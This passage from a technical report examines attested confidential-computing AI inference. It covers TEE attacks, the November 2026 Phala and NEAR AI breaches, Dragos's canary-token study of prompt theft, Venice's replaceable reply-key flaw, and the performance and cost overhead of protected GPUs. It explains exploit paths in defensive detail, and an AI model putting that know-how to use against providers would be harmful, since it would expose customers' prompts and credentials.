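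This protection fails if the root seed leaks, because anyone who has it can compute the seed for every version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. A cautious verifier would have to reject all evidence from that generation.

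Replacing the key also does little against TEE.fail, because the server still encrypts its memory in the same way and an owner with an interposer can extract the new key. DDRop doesn't require the key at all. Revocation works for individual chips known to be compromised, but an operator who forges evidence quietly may never be caught. If Intel instead revoked every processor of an affected type, honest operators could no longer produce valid evidence either.

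A lasting fix has to change the memory encryption itself, so that ciphertexts don't repeat and the processor can recognise old data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't do this on existing processors. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. New hardware would have to provide these protections for a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much, and Sakurai considers waiting for such hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

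## The November 2026 breaches at attested inference providers

In November 2026, intruders broke into two attested inference providers, Phala and NEAR AI, without needing the interposer or BIOS control that the attacks on Intel's and AMD's chips require. Phala was running a production server in a development mode, and NEAR AI was running a model server with a security flaw inside a properly measured machine. A customer who checked the attestation evidence would probably have had reason to refuse the Phala server, but the NEAR AI server would have passed the check.

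### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The Phala breach became public after a study by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos researchers sent almost two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November. Each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts. Anyone who used one of these planted secrets, called canary tokens, must have read the prompt that contained it.

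Suppose the valve seller tries this on three model providers that it reaches through one gateway. It sends key A to the first provider, key B to the second and key C to the third, each in a single request. A week later, somebody logs in with key B. The thief could have copied it at the gateway or at the second provider, but a thief at the gateway would probably have taken A and C too. If the seller repeats this with 200 keys and thieves only ever use the ones sent to the second provider, the leak is almost certainly at that provider.

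Dragos found thefts at three hosting providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest began in mid-July. In the largest theft, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the three providers.

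Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, under which a provider promises not to store the prompt. Customers had no more proof that a provider kept this promise than they have that it runs the model it names. The setting didn't stop intruders, and *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), Dragos's own account, found that some companies ignored it. One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts that told it not to collect or retain data.

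Dragos also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Hidden text can change the model's answer, so this affects more than privacy. A signature that covers a hash of the request the machine received, as NEAR AI's does, would reveal the addition.

Canaries can't detect a thief who stores the prompts but never tries the keys, and they can't show which model read them.

### Which providers OpenRouter removed

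OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to a pool of model providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, which it did not name. It also took 125 endpoints off its Zero Data Retention list, some only as a precaution, and notified all potentially affected customers. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

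Miller reports that the three providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a social media post by Jordan Nanos of the newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenRouter's announcement links to a Phala incident report, but it also links to notices from Novita and Together, which are not among the three, so a notice alone doesn't prove that a provider was removed. The traffic figures are stronger evidence that Phala was removed. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its business, and sent none after 11 November.

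Phala sells only TEE-based inference. Miller points out that such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented if they account for one of the three removals. Three cases are too few to conclude that TEE-based providers are less secure than ordinary ones. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists many other breaches from the same weeks, including one at the inference provider Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

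### Phala's development mode

Miller, citing Phala's incident report, says the intruder entered through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. The breached server was running in what Miller calls a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes because faults are hard to find in a machine that nobody can look inside. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported cases of Phala's production traffic passing through software left in a bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

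Whether a careful customer could have detected the mode depends on what it bypassed. If the server had started a development version of its operating system, its measurements would have differed from the production version's, and a client with the right reference values would have rejected the server. If the mode skipped attestation, the client would have received no valid evidence and should also have rejected the server. The worst case is a switch that the operator sets after the measurement, because the hashes would still match and only someone who had read the code would know about the switch.

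In May, six months before the breach, Miller's registry found a remote-login setting on Phala's machines. The server breached in November may have had a different one, but the May finding was a warning to customers that Phala ran development software in production.

Few customers could check the evidence themselves. An OpenRouter customer's encrypted connection is to OpenRouter, not to Phala, so the customer would have to encrypt the prompt separately for Phala's machine. OpenRouter could check the evidence for its customers, but its announcement doesn't mention doing so. OpenRouter plans to run its own canary tests, trace where providers forward requests, and ask for "appropriate assurances and validation" before it relists an endpoint.

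In June, Phala advertised "fail-closed forwarding" in *Private AI Gateway* (2026), meaning the gateway automatically blocks a request if verification fails. A customer who relies on this still has to verify that the gateway is running with its checks switched on.

Phala had a separate breach at the start of June. An attacker exploited a flaw in its cloud management API to change other customers' virtual machines, as Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains. The attacker installed a malicious start-up script on them, and Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the script may have read customers' decrypted secrets. Phala fixed the flaw and reversed the changes. Since dstack measures that script, the altered machines should have reported a new compose hash. A customer whose software checked the hash at every connection would have noticed the change, though perhaps only after the script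 had run.

### NEAR AI's correct hash of vulnerable code

Between 6 and 8 November, an intruder ran code on a NEAR AI inference server. Miller identifies three causes. SGLang, NEAR's model server, had an administrative function that could run code contained in incoming data. NEAR had not set the password meant to protect such functions. A bug in NEAR's own proxy let an outside request reach SGLang.

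From that server the intruder reached other parts of NEAR's infrastructure. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| What the intruder reached | Extent | Inside the TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, email addresses and some balances | About 100 users | Not stated |
| Agents' chat history, settings and logs | 18 agents on an old deployment | No |
| API keys exposed in logs | Two customers | Not stated |
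| Requests during processing | One server on 8 November, number not given | Yes |

NEAR says the intruder could have observed the requests in the last row, including those in confidential mode, but doesn't say that the intruder did so. It found no sign that anyone had accessed the stored conversations or uploaded files from Private Chat, the discontinued product whose user details the intruder downloaded. NEAR replaced the affected credentials and installed a fix on all its inference servers.

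According to NEAR's report, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from "a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The company says it will examine the inference software and surrounding services as rigorously as the enclave.

When The Hacker News published *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* on 10 November 2026, NEAR had not said which SGLang versions had the flaw or whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the affected server. Brave, a browser company, runs some chats with its Leo assistant on NEAR's machines, and NEAR had not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

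A customer who checked the server that day would have found a genuine chip, an approved compose hash, the right nonce and a properly bound key. These results were accurate, because the machine had loaded exactly the software that NEAR published. The intruder added code later, and it didn't change the measurements.

The intruder could probably have altered answers as well as read requests. The software that signs responses would have signed a false answer if SGLang had passed it one. NEAR doesn't report any such tampering, but the valve seller couldn't have detected it from the signature, and an altered price could cost the seller more than a leaked one.

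### The reviewers who nearly caught it

The evidence was still useful to anyone who read the files behind the hashes. NEAR's public configuration lists the options SGLang starts with, so a reader could see that none of them set an administrative password.

teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR software image since July. In August it warned that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September it added that only NEAR's proxy separated those functions from outside requests. It missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. In its own account of the incident, teemoon says that its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack.

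A warning about a missing password might have been enough reason to add one, even without a known attack. But NEAR didn't have to change anything in response to teemoon's reviews, and customers whose software checked only for an approved hash would not have seen the warning.

### A reply key that Venice could replace

Four volunteer reviews missed a flaw in Venice, which resells private inference based on NEAR AI's and Phala's systems. In one of Venice's modes, the customer's software encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The customer also sends a public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer.

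The security researcher KTibow found that this reply key travels outside the encrypted part of the request. On every request, Venice's server rewrites the field that holds the key. Suppose the valve seller's software sends reply key 17, and a dishonest employee at Venice replaces it with 42. The protected machine then encrypts its answer for the employee. The machine's evidence remains valid because it covers the machine's own key but not the customer's. KTibow also argues that Venice or Phala could get the model to repeat the earlier conversation in its answer, which would expose the prompts too.

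Miller traces the format to NEAR AI and says Phala kept it to support older clients. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted request and protecting the request as a whole would prevent the swap. Venice could still refuse to deliver a request but couldn't redirect the answer to itself.

The four reviews that missed this included Miller's own and two by Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program that encrypts requests to Venice. Bednar had noticed another weakness. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), he noted that Venice's encryption ended at a router instead of the machine that runs the model, but he thought the design could still work because the router was attested. So even people who examine the evidence closely can approve a system with a serious flaw.

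### Who checks the evidence

Such volunteers, and companies like teemoon that build on the services, do most of the checking of these providers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, which is zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. He also found no bug bounty program that covers the providers, so people who report flaws can't expect payment. dstack's project page lists Miller among its original contributors, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his criticism includes his own work.

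zkSecurity did examine the differences between dstack's development and production images. But an audit of the software can't determine which image an operator will start a year later. Customers have to check that themselves each time they connect.

Other companies have paid for more scrutiny. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch, and Cure53 (2026) tested ExpressVPN's enclave-based AI service in March. One of Cure53's findings was a lack of forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key can decrypt traffic recorded earlier. This is relevant to the thefts that Dragos found, because an attacker who copies encrypted prompts as they arrive could save them and read them if the key leaks.

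A professional team might have found the flaws at NEAR AI by attacking a test copy of the server. But one audit wouldn't have been enough, because any new image could have introduced another flaw, and teemoon reviewed dozens of images in about five months.

### What a client should refuse

The client should check the evidence itself and send nothing if a check fails. Venice recommends this for production use, but in its documentation it also accepts its own server's verification result for basic checks. A customer who relies on that result is trusting Venice to report accurately on its own service.

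Each incident suggests a rule for the client:

| Incident | What the customer could have found | What the client should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, June | A changed compose hash | Any hash that isn't on its list |
| Phala, November | Probably a development measurement, or no valid evidence | Development and debug modes, and missing evidence |
| NEAR AI | An approved hash, and a public configuration without a password | Builds that nobody has reviewed, or that have a known serious flaw |
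| Venice | Valid evidence that didn't cover the reply key | Protocols that let a gateway replace that key |

The rule for NEAR AI is the hardest to apply, because a list of approved builds can be out of date just after a flaw is repaired. Suppose the vulnerable build has the hash 50 and the repaired one has 62. On the day of the repair, a strict client's list still contains 50 but not 62, so the client accepts servers that haven't received the fix and refuses those that have. To prevent this, whoever maintains the list has to remove 50 as soon as they learn of the flaw, and review 62 quickly. The list should also expire after a few days, so that clients stop sending prompts if they stop receiving updates.

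In the valve negotiation, only the seller's software connects to the inference provider, so the manufacturer can't apply these rules itself. But if the seller runs its scaffold in a TEE, the manufacturer or its auditor can read the code and confirm that the scaffold refuses unapproved servers. The scaffold could also record the compose hash it accepted for each answer. If NEAR AI then announced a flaw in build 50, the manufacturer could look up which price quotes came from that build and ask the seller to confirm them.

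## What attested inference costs to run

A client that refuses unattested servers can use only providers whose machines run in protected mode, which slows the model down. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, protected mode reduced a server's output by anywhere from about 1% to more than a third, depending on the software, the model and the requests.

### NVIDIA's test of Qwen 3.5

The chip maker's own figures are near the low end. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in 2026, describes a test of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters that uses 17 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA ran it at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX, once with GPU protection off and once with it on. These are the vendor's results for answers of 1,024 tokens:

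| Requests at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompt | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompt | Per-token speed lost, 1,024-token prompt | Per-token speed lost, 8,192-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
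| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Only two of NVIDIA's 14 throughput results reach the 98% of normal performance that it advertises, though the average loss is still small at 3.9%. The company gives percentages without the underlying tokens per second, and its table omits the time to the first token, which it names as one of its metrics. The test used patches that reduce the overhead of protection, so an operator with standard software may see a larger loss.

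### What other studies found

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports similar results with well-tuned software and much worse ones without it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of up to 28%, even though Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells attested inference.

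Two studies rented single H100 GPUs from cloud companies. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), written at Mozilla-owned Anonym, used Google Cloud. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which had some support from Intel, used Microsoft's Azure. Another study, *EnclaveX* (2026), tested an H200.

| Study | GPUs and model | Requests | Tokens per second, off and on | Loss |
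|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 2,458 and 2,420 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200, Qwen3-8B | 64 at once | 11,137 and 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Yin and Wang, default setting | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 128 at once | 4,522 and 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Yin and Wang, one setting changed | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 128 at once | 4,522 and 4,104 | 9.2% |
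| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 per second | 1,459 and 1,239 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 per second | 994 and 820 | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | Various | – | 4.4–7.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 64 at once, 128 tokens in and out | – | 35–63% as reported |

The *EnclaveX* figures are probably too high to compare directly with the others. If throughput had fallen by 35%, the time between tokens would have risen by about 54%, but it rose by only 35%. *EnclaveX* may have divided the difference by the protected result instead of the unprotected one, in which case the actual losses were about 26% to 39%.

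In the Mozilla test, the wait for the first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. Requests arrived several times faster than the server could finish them, so most of that wait was probably time in a queue. A server with spare capacity would show a smaller difference. When Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second, its throughput fell by 1.1%.

Protected CPUs can also run a model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 on a single Intel processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. Compared with an unprotected machine, throughput and latency were about 5% to 6% worse with SGX and 6% to 11% worse with TDX. Models too large for one processor's memory performed worse, because the software placed data badly across two processors. With Llama2 7B, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU when there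 were few simultaneous requests, and about the same when there were 128.

### Where the overhead comes from

The GPU's calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Most of the slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU and from the links between GPUs.

A model server works in steps, each of which adds one token to every answer in progress. In each step, the CPU sends commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command. When they served eight requests with a nine-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. The extra 2.3 milliseconds, equivalent to the delay on about 185 commands, made each step 50% longer. If a larger model or a bigger batch took 45 milliseconds per step, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 5%.

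Software can reduce this slowdown by recording the commands for a whole step and sending them together. In a simplified test, this cut it from 141% to 4%.

Data transfers are a second source of delay. The GPU can't read the protected machine's memory directly, so the CPU encrypts the data and copies it through a shared buffer. On the B300, this reduced the transfer rate from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Transfers also have to wait for each other. A serving program normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but under protection the program waits for the copy. This wait caused most of the 38.9% loss in the table. With a patch that moves the wait to a separate thread, the loss on one GPU was usually about 1%, though Asad and Grunseid measured this with a different model.

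Memory encryption matters more for CPUs than for GPUs, and causes much of the performance loss in the CPU tests. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs only control which software may read their memory, and leave the weights in it unencrypted. Chrapek and colleagues had expected Blackwell to encrypt GPU memory and become slower as a result.

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting these links reduces their bandwidth by 10% to 18% and makes small messages take about four times as long. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt, but much less for each new token. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens and eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

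The valve seller's agent would probably be closer to the high end of the overhead range. It writes short messages, calls a stock database and waits for the buyer. While it waits, the server may move the conversation's saved state from GPU to CPU memory to make room for other customers. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, restoring such a state increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapping transfers reduced it to 413. A buyer would hardly notice an extra half second, but an agent that makes 50 short model calls for one quote could lose 25 seconds.

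### Start-up and encrypted weights

A protected machine also takes longer to get ready. *EnclaveX* measured 1.2 seconds for one attestation of a CPU and a GPU, with the verifier on the same computer. NEAR AI, a vendor, promises verification in under 30 seconds and a new server for a large model in under five minutes.

If the weights are secret, the machine also has to decrypt them inside the TEE after it passes attestation, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes. Asad and Grunseid measured a decryption speed of about 14 gigabytes per second on one processor core, so 400 gigabytes would take about half a minute, or less if several cores shared the work.

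Loading the weights into the GPU can take longer than decrypting them. The standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B on a protected B300. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several transfer channels in advance and using them in parallel. This would help a provider that adds servers when demand rises, since customers wait while a new server loads.

### From lost throughput to cost per million tokens

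A provider pays for a server by the hour, so its cost per token depends on how many tokens the server produces:

cost per million tokens = hourly price / (0.0036 × tokens per second)

If a B200 costs $4 an hour with or without protection, four cost $16 an hour. MiniMax-M2.7 generates 2,458 output tokens per second on four B200s without protection, so a million output tokens cost 16 / (0.0036 × 2,458), or $1.81. Protection raises that to $1.84. For Qwen3-8B on one GPU with standard software, protection raises the cost per million output tokens from $0.100 to $0.163.

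The second increase is 64%, although throughput fell by only 38.9%, because the cost per token rises by L / (1 - L) when protection removes a share L of the throughput. Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% instead of 15.0% and 17.5% because they divide by the protected throughput, which gives the increase in cost. They advise operators to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity. Cryptographic proofs add far more than 64%, since they take about 40 to 90 times as much computing as the answer itself.

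These costs are for a server that is always busy. If an ordinary provider keeps its MiniMax servers busy 60% of the time, its tokens cost $3.01 per million. An attested provider with fewer customers might keep its servers busy only 30% of the time and pay $6.12 per million, and idle time would add far more to that cost than encryption does.

### How many GPUs can work together

The largest model that a provider can protect depends on how many GPUs fit inside one protected machine. NVIDIA first allowed only one. In August 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025), a protected machine could use eight Hopper GPUs but only one B200. By late 2026, NVIDIA supported these combinations:

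| Hardware | GPUs protected together | Encrypted links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | Not needed |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 1 | Not needed |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes |

Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which leaves room for requests in progress. At 16 bits it would need 2,000 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. Most open-weight models are smaller. OpenRouter's *Phala* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, among Phala's models.

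Models that need more than one server are harder to protect. Large services often use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers, with fast direct connections between their GPUs. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode blocks these connections, so the data has to be encrypted and sent through the CPUs, which is slower. This could be a serious obstacle for the largest closed models, although their developers don't publish their sizes.

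NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin NVL72 may remove this limit. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to protect a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" but gives no measurements. Protecting a whole rack also makes the attestation evidence more complicated. According to an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system is still an open challenge.

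A small model may not need all the GPUs in a server, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers the company's design for protected containers, requires them all to belong to one protected machine. Yin and Wang did split a B300 server between two customers, each with its own GPUs. But the host's software sets up the switches between the GPUs, and neither customer's evidence covered that software.

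Renting protected GPUs can be difficult too. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists protected H100s only on a single-GPU machine type in three zones, and customers can't cluster or reserve them. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get these machines only as spot capacity, which Google can take back, or by waiting until one is free. Neither option suits a provider that has promised constant service.

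### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Each new release creates work that a provider without attestation can skip. Engineers have to make the build reproducible, publish its reference values and give reviewers time to read the changes. Clients then need the new values before the first server switches to the new release, and the old servers have to keep running until enough clients have updated.

The cost per token depends heavily on how many tokens the provider handles. Suppose a provider releases a build every four days and pays $600 for each review, or $150 a day. At 50 billion tokens a day, within the range Phala handled before its breach, the reviews add $0.003 per million tokens. At 100 million tokens a day, they add $1.50 per million, which could double the price of a cheap model.

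Finding faults also takes longer. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in protected mode because the measurements could leak secrets, and Google's protected TDX machines can't save a copy of the kernel's memory after a crash. Engineers can try to reproduce a fault on an unprotected machine, but a fault that depends on timing may not appear there. They may be tempted to use a development mode instead, but Phala's breach showed that this is risky.

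Attestation also takes work on the counterparty's side. Its software can check a quote in seconds, once per connection, but somebody has to decide which measurements to accept. If the manufacturer deals with 50 valve sellers and each changes its scaffold every week, it has to do 50 reviews a week. If all the buyers trusted the same verifier, as in the passport model, each build would need only one review.

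### Prices and the scale of use

List prices don't show much of a premium for attestation. The comparison is between Phala's product page for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model (*Z.ai*, 2026), and Parasail's price for ordinary access to the same model (*Pricing built for growth*).

| GLM-5.1, per million tokens | Phala, attested | Parasail, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.21 | $1.40 |
| Output | $4.20 | $4.40 |
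| Repeated input | No separate price listed | $0.26 |

The last row could matter most to an agent, because its scaffold resends the whole conversation with each request. If 90% of the input is repeated, Parasail's average input price falls to about $0.37 per million tokens. Phala's stays at $1.21 unless it offers a discount that its page doesn't show. List prices also don't reveal a provider's costs, since it may sell at a loss to attract customers.

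Few customers on OpenRouter use attested inference. Miller estimates that in November 2026 TEE providers carried at most 125 billion of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, or 0.5%. Much of this traffic went to Phala until OpenRouter removed Phala as a provider. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports that Phala's traffic was still zero on 27 November.

Price may explain part of the low share. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that developers increasingly choose cheaper open-weight models for easier tasks, and these customers may not pay extra for attestation. But attested access to GLM-5.1 had a slightly lower list price, so price can't be the whole explanation.

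A more likely reason is that attestation does little for most OpenRouter customers, because few run software that checks the evidence. Other providers promise not to keep prompts, which looks similar on a list of options and takes no effort to use. Customers who want a closed model can't get it from a TEE provider such as Phala.

OpenRouter's figures also leave out systems such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing. In these systems, the company pays for the servers and the phone's software checks the attestation evidence, so people use them without choosing a provider or reading a hash.
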